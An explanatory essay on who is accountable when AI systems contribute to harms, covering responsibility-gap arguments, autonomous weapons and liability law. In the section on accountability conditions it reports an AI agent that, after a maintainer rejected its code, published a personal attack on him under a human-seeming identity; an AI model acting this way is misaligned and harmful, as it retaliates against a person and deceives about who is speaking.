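# Human accountability when AI systems take part in decisions, from misinformation to military targeting

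## What accountability is, and how AI enters a decision

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Courts, armies, companies and newspapers all depend on it, and they now give parts of their decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score defendants, rank targets, process benefit claims or write news copy. When such a decision harms someone, it can be hard to say who owes the explanation. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean that a person caused a harm, deserves blame for it, has to answer for it or has to pay for it.

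### Four questions about one accident

Don Gotterbarn, who writes on the ethics of computing, describes an accident that helps to keep these meanings apart. A programmer had the job of writing code that would move an X-ray device up or down a pole to whatever height a technician set. He solved that puzzle and gave no thought to where a patient might be. Later a technician set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient still lay underneath, and the machine crushed the patient to death. (The case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012).)

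On the usual test, both of them caused the death, since it would not have happened without what each of them did. The same is true of whoever bought the machine. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) therefore distinguishes being one causal factor among many from being the cause that people single out. Singling out a cause takes a further judgement about what we expect of someone in that position. Thompson also revises the test for cases in which another person would have done the same thing. If "someone else would have done it" excused one official, it would excuse every possible replacement too. Under his revised test, an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.

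Some theorists go further and treat causation as a matter of degree. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* takes an example from Chockler and Halpern, in which eleven committee members choose between two candidates. If the vote is 6–5, any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone. If it is 11–0, five others would have had to switch before any single vote became decisive, and most people feel that each voter is then less responsible for the result.

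Moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of blame or praise, requires more than causing an outcome. Most accounts set two conditions. The control condition requires that the person had some influence over the outcome and was free to choose. The knowledge condition requires that the person could know what might follow. In the X-ray room, the technician had control, because one setting moved the machine, but she did not know about the patient. The programmer had no control that day, because he had finished the code long before and was somewhere else.

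Neither of these failures settles whether they deserve blame. The programmer did control the design while he was writing it, and Gotterbarn thinks he had a duty to consider patients then. On Thompson's account, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and they are negligent if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if no one could have foreseen the particular accident. Thompson also qualifies the plea "I had no choice". Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, still chooses between those options even though he did not choose to face them.

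Accountability is a relation between people rather than a person's state of mind. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. A description of any such arrangement must specify who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The actor need not be at fault. A company officer may have to answer because of rank, or because nobody else can explain what happened. The head of the hospital might likewise have to explain the X-ray accident to a health regulator without ever having seen the machine.

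Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and it can exist without moral blame. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so a manufacturer might owe money to a patient's family even if every employee had behaved well. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, worries that people tend to stop looking once they have found someone to pay, so no one else has to answer for the harm. She understands accountability as extending to everyone connected with the outcome. Still, these ideas overlap considerably. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, points out that a person can be morally responsible without being accountable, and the reverse, but that criminal law generally does deal with moral wrongs.

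### How much of the decision the machine takes

An organisation can hand over more or less of a decision to a computer system. At the lowest degree, the system advises, as when a judge reads a computed risk score along with the rest of the file before passing sentence. At a higher degree, the system proposes and a person approves, as when software produces a list of targets and an officer accepts or rejects each one. Both kinds of software are called decision-support systems. At the highest degree, the system acts alone. Examples are a speed camera that issues fines and an autonomous weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

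Writers on weapons usually use slightly different categories, based on whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop". In Oimann's examples, the operator of a remotely piloted drone is in the loop because she picks the target and controls the attack. The crew of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, is on the loop because it supervises the system and can step in. Oimann's example of a weapon with people out of the loop is the Kargu-2, a drone that, according to a United Nations panel, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator.

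A single setting can change which of these labels fits a weapon, by moving it from acting alone to waiting for approval. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun station, can in theory fire automatically, but its manufacturer says that all its customers require an operator to type in a password first. People also disagree about where the loop begins. The US Defense Science Board argued in a 2012 report that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors, because people still decide what a system is for and write the rules for its use.

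Delegation can also move a decision from one group of people to another. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can let him off with a warning. Once a camera and a database replace the officer, that discretion passes to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into code, a shift that Bovens and Zouridis traced through public administration. Even when people keep the formal power to object, they may not use it. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because their captains believed that its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. The tendency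 to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

Three roles recur in decisions that involve AI. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it to use, and the operator works with it or approves its output in the particular case. One company can fill all three. According to Oimann, the older practice was to hold either the developers or the users responsible for a machine's effects, and most legal systems blamed the developers when the machine did not perform within the limits they had specified. This approach works best when someone can state those limits exactly.

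### Many hands and the barriers to accountability

Finding the right person to hold responsible was difficult before AI. Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought that the two usual replies, based on hierarchical and collective responsibility, both distorted the idea of responsibility.

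In his later *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that different people in an organisation may meet different conditions of blame. Those who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it, though he adds that often they should have known. The harm can also exceed the sum of individual faults, as it can after an oil spill or a financial crisis, even when everyone who made a mistake is blamed for their part.

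The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its software contained errors, its testing was inadequate, its interface was bad, its makers had exaggerated its reliability, and accident reports got too little follow-up. One operator testified that she had got used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, since each person's error might not have been fatal without the others.

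When several people are responsible for a harm, each person's share is not necessarily small. Suppose two assassins, acting independently, both shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her. According to *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, each is fully responsible for her death, although in practice people tend to hold one person less responsible once they have identified another who is responsible.

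In 1996 Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and described three other barriers to accountability. Programmers treat "bugs" as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. People blame the computer, which she compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. And software companies claim strong ownership of their products while using licences to disclaim liability for what those products do. Twenty-five years later, she and Cooper, with colleagues, revisited the four barriers to ask what machine learning had changed.

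Programmers wrote the rules for older software, but a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, so it can do things that nobody wrote down. If developers train a program to tell wolves from huskies, and every wolf in their pictures stands in snow while the huskies are in towns, the program may learn to sort the pictures by the snow. It would then label a wolf in a street a husky, although no engineer chose snow as a test. This can be difficult to discover afterwards because people cannot simply read a large model's calculations as reasons, and secrecy can make it harder. A 2016 investigation of a risk-assessment tool in American courts showed that judges did not fully understand how it arrived at its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

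AI makes it easier to use old excuses for harm. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a program that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its makers can say that they always expected some errors and that the program is performing as promised. If the patient rejects an average as an answer to her own case, they can call the miss a bug. They can also blame chance, since merely changing the order of a tumour-detection model's training examples can noticeably alter how well it performs. More people are involved, too, because many developers start from a model that another company has already trained, and that model was itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still call tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address.

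### An air strike and a false article

Two invented decisions show where control and knowledge can drop out.

Suppose an army uses a program that scores buildings by how likely they are to house enemy commanders. A company trained it on phone records, drone video and lists of earlier targets. A ministry official bought it and ruled that any building scoring above 80 out of 100 should go to an analyst. One night a house scores 91, mostly because of a phone that used to belong to a militia officer. The officer sold the phone a month ago to a shopkeeper, who lives in the house with his family. The analyst looks at the file for a minute and approves the target. A commander signs, a pilot releases the bomb, and it kills the family.

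The company's engineers controlled what the program learned from. They had never heard of this house, and they might struggle to explain its score even now, because nobody wrote a rule about second-hand phones. The official controlled the threshold. He knew from tests that about one in ten buildings above it would be a mistake, but he could not know which. The analyst, who is the operator here, could have refused, but she did not know the crucial fact that the phone had been sold. The sale did not appear on her screen, and a longer look might or might not have revealed it. The commander could also have refused, but he knew less than the analyst because he saw her approval and not the file. The pilot controlled the release of the bomb and knew only a set of coordinates.

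The gaps would have been in different places if the program had been given more or less of the decision. If it had only advised, the analyst would have had to build her own case for the strike and would have had more occasion to ask who was using the phone. If it had acted alone, neither she nor the commander would have taken part, and the last human judgement about which buildings to hit would have been the official's choice of the number 80, perhaps months earlier.

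In the case of the false article, nobody is in the analyst's position. A news site runs three AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as publishing a text, without a person approving each step. All three use a language model that the site rents from its developer. One agent summarises court documents, another turns the summaries into articles, and the third checks the articles and publishes them. The first agent confuses two names in its summary of a fraud trial and lists a doctor who appeared as a witness as the defendant. The second agent then writes an article accusing her of the fraud. The third compares the article with the summary instead of the court record and finds that they match. It publishes the article at three in the morning, and other sites have copied the story by breakfast.

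*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how errors can spread and grow when one agent's output becomes another's input, and how people find these errors hard to detect or attribute. In this case, no one at the site knew the article existed until the doctor telephoned. The editor had control on the day she allowed the agents to publish unattended, but she knew only in general terms that language models sometimes state falsehoods. The developer knew the same thing, probably with better figures, but had little say in how the site arranged its checks. The editors who copied the story had full control over their own pages and could have consulted the public court record.

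Each of these people can truthfully say that they did not know, or that they could not have stopped the harm by then. Whether that excuses them depends on what they should have found out and whether their earlier choices count as control. Philosophers disagree on both points. Some conclude that such cases can leave a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although no one can fairly be blamed for it.

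## The view that AI causes harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Fair blame is usually thought to require control and knowledge, and Matthias argues that learning machines can leave nobody with either. Most of his examples are peaceful, including lifts, a robot dog and a Mars rover.

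### How makers lose control

Matthias thinks that the operating manual settles who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The manual specifies how the machine will respond to what the operator does, and so it passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. A man who burns down his house with a candle is solely to blame, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Occasionally nobody is to blame, as when a technician on Earth is steering a rover through a Martian sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover drops into a hole. We would not blame the technician, and society would absorb the loss.

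Now suppose the rover learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and later steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that his method was sound, that he coded it correctly, and that the turn into the hole depended on data the rover collected on Mars, which were not part of his program. On this view, neither had enough control to be responsible.

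Matthias describes this loss of control as gradual. A programmer can inspect every line of a conventional program. In a neural network, what the system has learned is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read, so engineers can only test it from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further because the trials can continue while the system is in use. For example, a system that controls the lifts in a 90-storey tower must adapt when a week-long conference fills the 34th floor. Some of its trials will go badly, and an engineer cannot remove those errors without removing the learning. In genetic programming, the engineer no longer writes the code, because simulated evolution produces it.

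Matthias thinks that having a person supervise the machine often fails to solve the problem, either because the machine has information that the supervisor lacks or because it works too fast. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsies, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every result, nobody would need the system. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. A healthy patient can therefore receive a terrifying diagnosis because of a design choice that was probably right.

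The last premise is that we will not give up learning machines, because traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated for fixed programs. Society must therefore either forgo these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that they will sometimes act in ways for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had enough control". Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, because it does not guarantee against errors. But we often blame people because they had that kind of knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will step out, but on Thompson's account she is negligent if she should have known that such accidents were probable. Matthias allows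 in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter, though it may be the main question for a passenger stuck on the 34th floor.

His argument also fits some current systems better than others. Large language models typically finish training before release, so the developer can at least test the model that customers will get, although its weights remain as unreadable as he described.

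### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war at a time when the US Army hoped to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. He asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what we would normally call a war crime. In his example, the weapon kills for reasons that could not justify the killing, rather than because of a mere malfunction, and a human who did the same would immediately be charged. Sparrow then considers who might be held responsible.

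The programmers built the weapon to be autonomous, that is, to make choices they had not specified. If they did this competently and were honest about the risks, such a choice is not evidence that they did their work badly.

Sparrow opposes making the commanding officer who ordered a weapon's use answer for whatever followed, because the officer would sometimes be entirely responsible for actions over which he had no control. Danaher (2017) quotes this objection in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* as the classic statement of the argument. Holding the officer responsible becomes more unfair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

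The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. The weapons Sparrow imagines are independent enough for people to deny responsibility for what the weapons do, but too unlike people for blame to mean anything to them.

Sparrow's final premise is the moral claim that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. On his view, it is wrong to use autonomous weapons if they cause deaths for which nobody can be held responsible in this way. At least for weapons, he thus chooses the option in Matthias's dilemma that Matthias thought unrealistic.

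An argument by elimination works only if the list of people who might be to blame is complete. This list leaves out the minister who approved the purchase and the person who certified the weapon as ready for use. The argument also assumes that the weapon's choice is the only act to judge. But an officer who sends a weapon he cannot control into a town has also acted, and his decision looks worse the less control he has.

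Defenders of the gap have a good answer to this, which is that blame for taking a risk is different from blame for a massacre. If soldiers had deliberately shot the same people, we would call them murderers, so it seems inadequate to conclude only that an officer was somewhat reckless (a criminal court would also have to consider his intent). On this view, somebody may be to blame, but not for anything as grave as what happened. This claim is more modest than Sparrow's and, I think, harder to refute.

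### Gaps other than blame

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the problem is several problems with different causes, only one of which concerns blame. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for presenting the problem as new and intractable.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this the culpability gap. In their example, a driver uses a car manufacturer's automated driving system, which runs on one company's software and another's machine learning and draws on data from other drivers. A public agency sets the standards. The car has an avoidable crash, but each participant can truthfully claim that they could not reasonably have predicted or prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation and will have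 no legitimate target for their resentment. They add that bureaucracies and corporations were producing such gaps long before machines could learn.

The moral accountability gap is a loss of people's ability to explain themselves to one another. For example, a doctor reaches a diagnosis with the help of a deep-learning system, and her patient asks for the reasons. The diagnosis may be correct, but she cannot explain it, and the system's designers could not fully explain it either.

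They speak of a public accountability gap when a public body owes the explanation to citizens. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not disclose why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some US states had failed.

The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. The manager of a technology company may believe that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that protecting users' privacy is not her job. Soldiers may know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

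This wider list makes the problem look bigger, but it adds little support for the claim that nobody is to blame. A contractor who refuses to explain a failure could have explained it. The manager's ignorance looks negligent, and negligent ignorance is not an excuse. Of the four, only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the strict sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope that better-designed systems can narrow it, but they accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and even morally acceptable.

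### An attempt at proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, want to replace this sort of argument with a theorem. Their preprint sets out four axioms that any legitimate division of responsibility for an outcome must satisfy:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what that person did and knew at the time.
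- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem applies to feedback loops in which people and AI agents keep responding to each other, as when trading programs and human traders adjust to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply each agent's two scores, and we can call the lowest product among the agents in the loop L.

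They then argue that some outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that no member, human or machine, can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − L. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − L. In a loop with n members, the shares therefore add up to at most n × (1 − L). If L is greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is below 1 and completeness fails. For example, if a loop has three members and L is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to no one. Audits can help only if they make the agents more predictable, which in this model means less autonomous.

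None of the paper's three worked examples reaches the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, but both would need more than 0.667. In the third, officials review the output of four AI systems but give them no feedback, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga get a case above the threshold only by increasing the trading agents' autonomy. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this confirms the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real deployments. The theorem would not apply to the false article about the doctor either, since its three agents passed their work in one direction and no person was in a loop with them.

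Real institutions violate several of these axioms, often on purpose. Strict liability ignores the foreseeability bound, because a manufacturer may have to pay in full for a harm it could not foresee. A company officer may have to answer for a failure because of her rank even if she had no effect on it, which violates attributability. Completeness fails when society absorbs a loss, as in the case of the Mars technician. It also fails under joint-and-several liability, because a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, so the shares add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine in support of completeness, although it contradicts their own formula.

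Even if most of these rules concern payment and the axioms describe fair blame, the foreseeability bound is implausible for blame too. Suppose a sniper takes a shot with a one-in-twenty chance of success and kills his victim. Under the axiom he bears at most 5 per cent of the responsibility and nobody bears the rest, even though he acted alone and without any AI. The axioms can therefore conflict without machines or feedback loops. The paper's proof that a complete division of responsibility always exists below the threshold avoids such cases by assuming that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1.

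### Conditions that defeat accountability

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use literature and interviews to ask when accountability for AI is unachievable "regardless of effort". In March 2026 they searched the Scopus database for publications that mentioned AI or algorithms together with "unaccountable" and related words, and found 472. Screening titles and abstracts left 14. Following citations forwards and backwards brought the number to 31, and a full reading reduced it to 15. They then reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted with technical, legal and other AI professionals for a broader project.

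The result is a list of 20 conditions in nine categories.

| Category | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, suppliers and AI sub-agents, or powerful firms escape the rules |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor in question |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building AI do not know them |
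| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain the system's output or trace it to a source |
| Moral incapacity | The actor cannot understand or feel consequences |
| Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its overseers, or oversight decays as staff and software change |
| Accountability displacement | People pass the blame on, defer to the machine or hold responsibility only on paper |
| Ideological rationalization | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
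| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability |

The interviews added a point missing from the 15 papers, that people who build AI are often unaware of the ethical guidelines and industry standards meant for them. The search is biased, because looking for the word "unaccountable" will mostly turn up writing about failure. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the number of passages on each condition reflects how much support it has in the sources, not how common it is.

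Nguyen and colleagues applied their list of 20 conditions to a case involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in the case, yet they also write that the operator could have prevented the agent's behaviour. Being unable to find the responsible person is a serious problem, but it is different from there being no such person.

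Much of the list has the same weakness as evidence for a true gap. People who shift blame onto others, or who put profit before safety, are obvious candidates for blame. "Regardless of effort" also means only regardless of effort within the existing arrangements. Nguyen and colleagues think that clearer roles would remove some of the conditions, and that new laws or incentives could remove most of the others. They apply the label "conceptually unachievable" only to cases where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities, as when someone tries to hold the AI system itself to account. Even then, a law could make a human liable without fault.

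### A harm with nobody careless behind it

Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. A case is easy if an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator uses it for an unlawful strike, because the machine is then merely a wrongdoer's tool. In a hard case, the machine causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The view holds only if hard cases exist, and identifying one requires checking for carelessness at every earlier stage, including by whoever chose the training data, set the error threshold, skipped a test or decided that the system was good enough to use.

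Matthias's cancer patient may pass this test. The designers told everyone about the false alarms, and the alternative was no diagnosis at all. But her case also resembles that of a patient who suffers a known side effect of a well-tested drug, and few people would look for someone to blame there. The more careful everyone has been, the more the harm resembles an ordinary accident, for which nobody expects to find a culprit. Sparrow's weapon doesn't raise this difficulty, because what it does looks like a crime. But it is much less clear that a careful person would ever have deployed it, and those who deny that there are responsibility gaps emphasize this.

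Matthias and Sparrow argue from imagined cases, and neither of the 2026 papers estimates how often real ones occur. Real cases are probably a small minority of the serious harms that lead to investigations, since investigators so often find that people took shortcuts, as they did with the Therac-25. In the hypothetical air strike, the official knew the error rate when he set his threshold, so he would have trouble showing that he had taken enough care.

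Routine use of AI on a large scale may cause harm even when nobody is at fault. If a well-tested diagnostic system makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 scans, and hospitals run ten million scans a year, it will harm 1,000 patients annually. Such cases could become a larger share of AI harms as developers and deployers eliminate those caused by carelessness. They will also be hard to count, because when nobody can reconstruct why a system failed, nobody can tell whether someone was at fault.

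## The view that people and institutions remain responsible

People can be at fault for using a machine even if they could not predict exactly what it would do. Most writers who reject the responsibility gap rely on some version of this idea. Philosophers usually apply it to whoever took the risk or gave the order, while lawyers apply it to whoever must pay.

### Blame for taking the risk

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle by herself. She releases it without trying to identify or reduce the dangers, although she will then be unable to control it or predict its behaviour precisely. The vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks we would hold her responsible even though she had no control over that particular mistake, because she should have done more before releasing the vehicle. She would be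 more blameworthy if she had known that the risk was high, and more blameworthy still if she had wanted to hurt someone.

Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. He thinks believers in the gap who reject this restriction must excuse reckless people merely because their machines were autonomous, which hardly anyone would defend. Those who accept it must describe cases that meet it, in which behaviour is blameless when an autonomous system causes the harm but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused it. Königs thinks nobody has specified such cases.

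Autonomy may make a difference to blame because, as Matthias points out, nobody can inspect a neural network line by line. Engineers who release a conventional program with a fatal error have probably failed to check it properly, but they may release a neural network with an equally dangerous flaw after the best testing anyone could do. This would not excuse carelessness, and a careful person might still refuse to release something that nobody can inspect, especially a weapon.

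In a different reply, which Königs mentions in a footnote, Danaher holds that negligence is not enough for retributive blame, the kind that would justify making a wrongdoer suffer. Königs answers that if negligence excuses people, it does so whatever tool they used, so the machine's autonomy does not create the gap.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes a drone whose commander has ordered it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender, because it has wrongly identified them as legitimate targets. Believers in the gap argue that the commander did not control this bombing and so is not responsible for it. Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, and he adopts a strict definition of it. A commander controls an outcome if he can give an order such that:

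- if he gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time meets this test. The commander who ordered the patrol does not meet it for the bombing of the surrendering column, since in similar situations the drone might have bombed someone else or nobody. But Himmelreich argues that this commander does control a broader outcome, that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none. This "probabilistic outcome" includes the risk of killing the wrong people, and the commander can be responsible for taking that risk.

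Two of Himmelreich's examples support this. In one, a killer operates a machine that randomly kills one of his two captives. He cannot control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible. In the other, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander hoped for the opposite, but he still has to answer for the decision. Himmelreich thinks military commanders will usually meet the knowledge condition as well. Anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes pick the wrong target, and armies test their weapons before using them.

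The probabilistic outcome covers everything that might happen once the drone takes off, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether the drone goes out at all. A commander has the same control over a drone that misidentifies one target in a million as over one that misidentifies one in ten, so the difference in blame must come from his knowledge of the error rate. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count. He also claims only that the commander is answerable, meaning that the commander must explain his decision and perhaps apologise for the harm. Whether the commander deserves blame depends on the evidence he had and the duties of his role.

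Believers in the gap can also use Himmelreich's own definition against him. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, although a person who had done it would be. Since he denies that the commander is responsible for the bombing of this particular column, the bombing seems to fit the definition if nobody else is responsible for it either. Himmelreich could reply that the random killer is likewise responsible only for the fact that one captive or the other dies, and that this hardly excuses him. But every possible result of the killer's machine was a murder, whereas many possible results of the patrol were lawful, so the comparison is weaker support for the claim that the commander deserves serious blame.

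Armies already expect commanders to answer for people they do not fully control. A US Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes makes them responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, extends this to autonomous weapons by treating them as agents within the chain of command, which limits the weapons' autonomy and spreads responsibility across the levels of the chain. The same reasoning applies to the editor who did not choose to defame the doctor but did choose to let three AI agents publish unattended. The comparison with human subordinates is limited, because when soldiers massacre prisoners, we can blame the soldiers as well as their commander. If a machine does it, either the commander takes the soldiers' share of the blame too or nobody does.

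### Whether a gap would matter

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would do little harm even if they existed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that the gap never protects careless people, so it is still just to blame them, punish them and make them pay. But his reply concerns the penalties people may justly face, which can differ from those they actually face. If nobody can reconstruct why a system failed, a careless developer may look just like a careful one, and she will have less reason to take care.

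Königs also disputes Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The usual rules for fighting justly require armies to attack only military targets, to keep foreseen harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means feasible. An army can obey or break all three whether or not anyone is responsible. Sparrow's deeper reason is that we show contempt for our enemies if we kill them and nobody accepts responsibility. Königs answers that we can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or observing a minute of silence. He thinks the best way is to avoid killing civilians, and autonomous weapons might turn out to be better at that.

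A monument, however, does not tell a widow why her husband died, so Sparrow's defenders could fairly object that Königs has reduced respect to a gesture. But someone can owe her an explanation without being to blame for the death. Her claim to an explanation therefore supports accountability more clearly than it supports Sparrow's ban.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that a responsibility gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows. If we can trace the harm to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, we were wrong to demand a culprit, so there is still no gap.

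The second half of this argument assumes that it is never reasonable to want a culprit when there isn't one, which believers in the gap dispute. Nobody looks for a culprit after a landslide, but we normally put people on trial for acts like bombing surrendering soldiers. If it is appropriate to want someone to blame for such a bombing, then something is missing when nobody is to blame, whether or not we call it a gap. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some machines might bear certain kinds of responsibility. That would supply a culprit, but it faces Sparrow's objection that punishing a machine is pointless.

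### Responsibility by agreement

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the US Naval Academy, approaches responsibility through institutions rather than individual guilt. In its main example, a drone enters a room ahead of the soldiers, classifies someone inside as a combatant in a split second, and kills him. The drone relies on radar and other sensors whose data no commander could follow at that speed. The paper concludes that it would be unfair to hold the commander fully responsible, and that institutions should divide responsibility according to fair rules, much as they distribute income.

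The rules are fair if people would agree to them without knowing which position they would hold, an idea the paper takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Someone who knew she would be a defence executive might design rules that protect executives. If she might instead be a young lieutenant deciding whether to send in the drone, she would want the executives, politicians and procurement officials to share the consequences. She would not exempt lieutenants altogether, because she might be one of the people who had to answer for the lieutenants' choices.

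The paper also assigns different consequences to different parties. The company that designed the drone might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose his chance of promotion, and others might face criminal liability or public condemnation. This approach can hold accountable people whom an investigation of the strike would probably ignore, such as defence consultants. The paper's author, who teaches military ethics, has seen simulations that consultants use to test tactics. These simulations contain no civilians, yet they indirectly influence what the armed forces buy.

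The paper's imagined agreement leaves out the people the drone may kill, because we imagine occupying only positions in the system that produces and uses the weapon. The paper does call for institutions to protect civilians' rights, but someone who might turn out to be one of the people at risk would probably demand stricter rules than someone who could only be a lieutenant or an executive.

Believers in the gap make a more basic objection, that this addresses a different question. An institution can decide by rule who pays damages and who loses a promotion. But public condemnation and criminal punishment normally imply that a person has done wrong, and imposing them on someone only because of the post they held would be unjust. The paper openly moves away from "direct moral responsibility", so it is better read as an alternative to finding someone to blame than as proof that such a person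 exists.

### What existing law can do

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that American courts rarely need new laws to deal with new technology. Defamation law, for example, has never required that a person write the offending words. A telephone company was liable for a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Existing law can likewise hold manufacturers liable for defective AI products and users liable for using them negligently.

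Dickinson concedes that AI puts these rules under strain. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may be its code, its training data or an interaction between several subsystems, and the victim may be unable to prove which. Courts have several ways to respond:

- They can presume negligence if accidents of that kind do not ordinarily happen without it, and leave the defendant to prove otherwise. The classic case, from 1863, involved a pedestrian hit by a barrel of flour as he passed below a dealer's window.
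- They can impose strict liability.
- They can follow the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would count an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that do the same task.
- They can leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance.

Dickinson's claim is more modest than it sounds. He shows that the law has a way to decide each case, but he counts leaving the victim without compensation as one of the possible outcomes.

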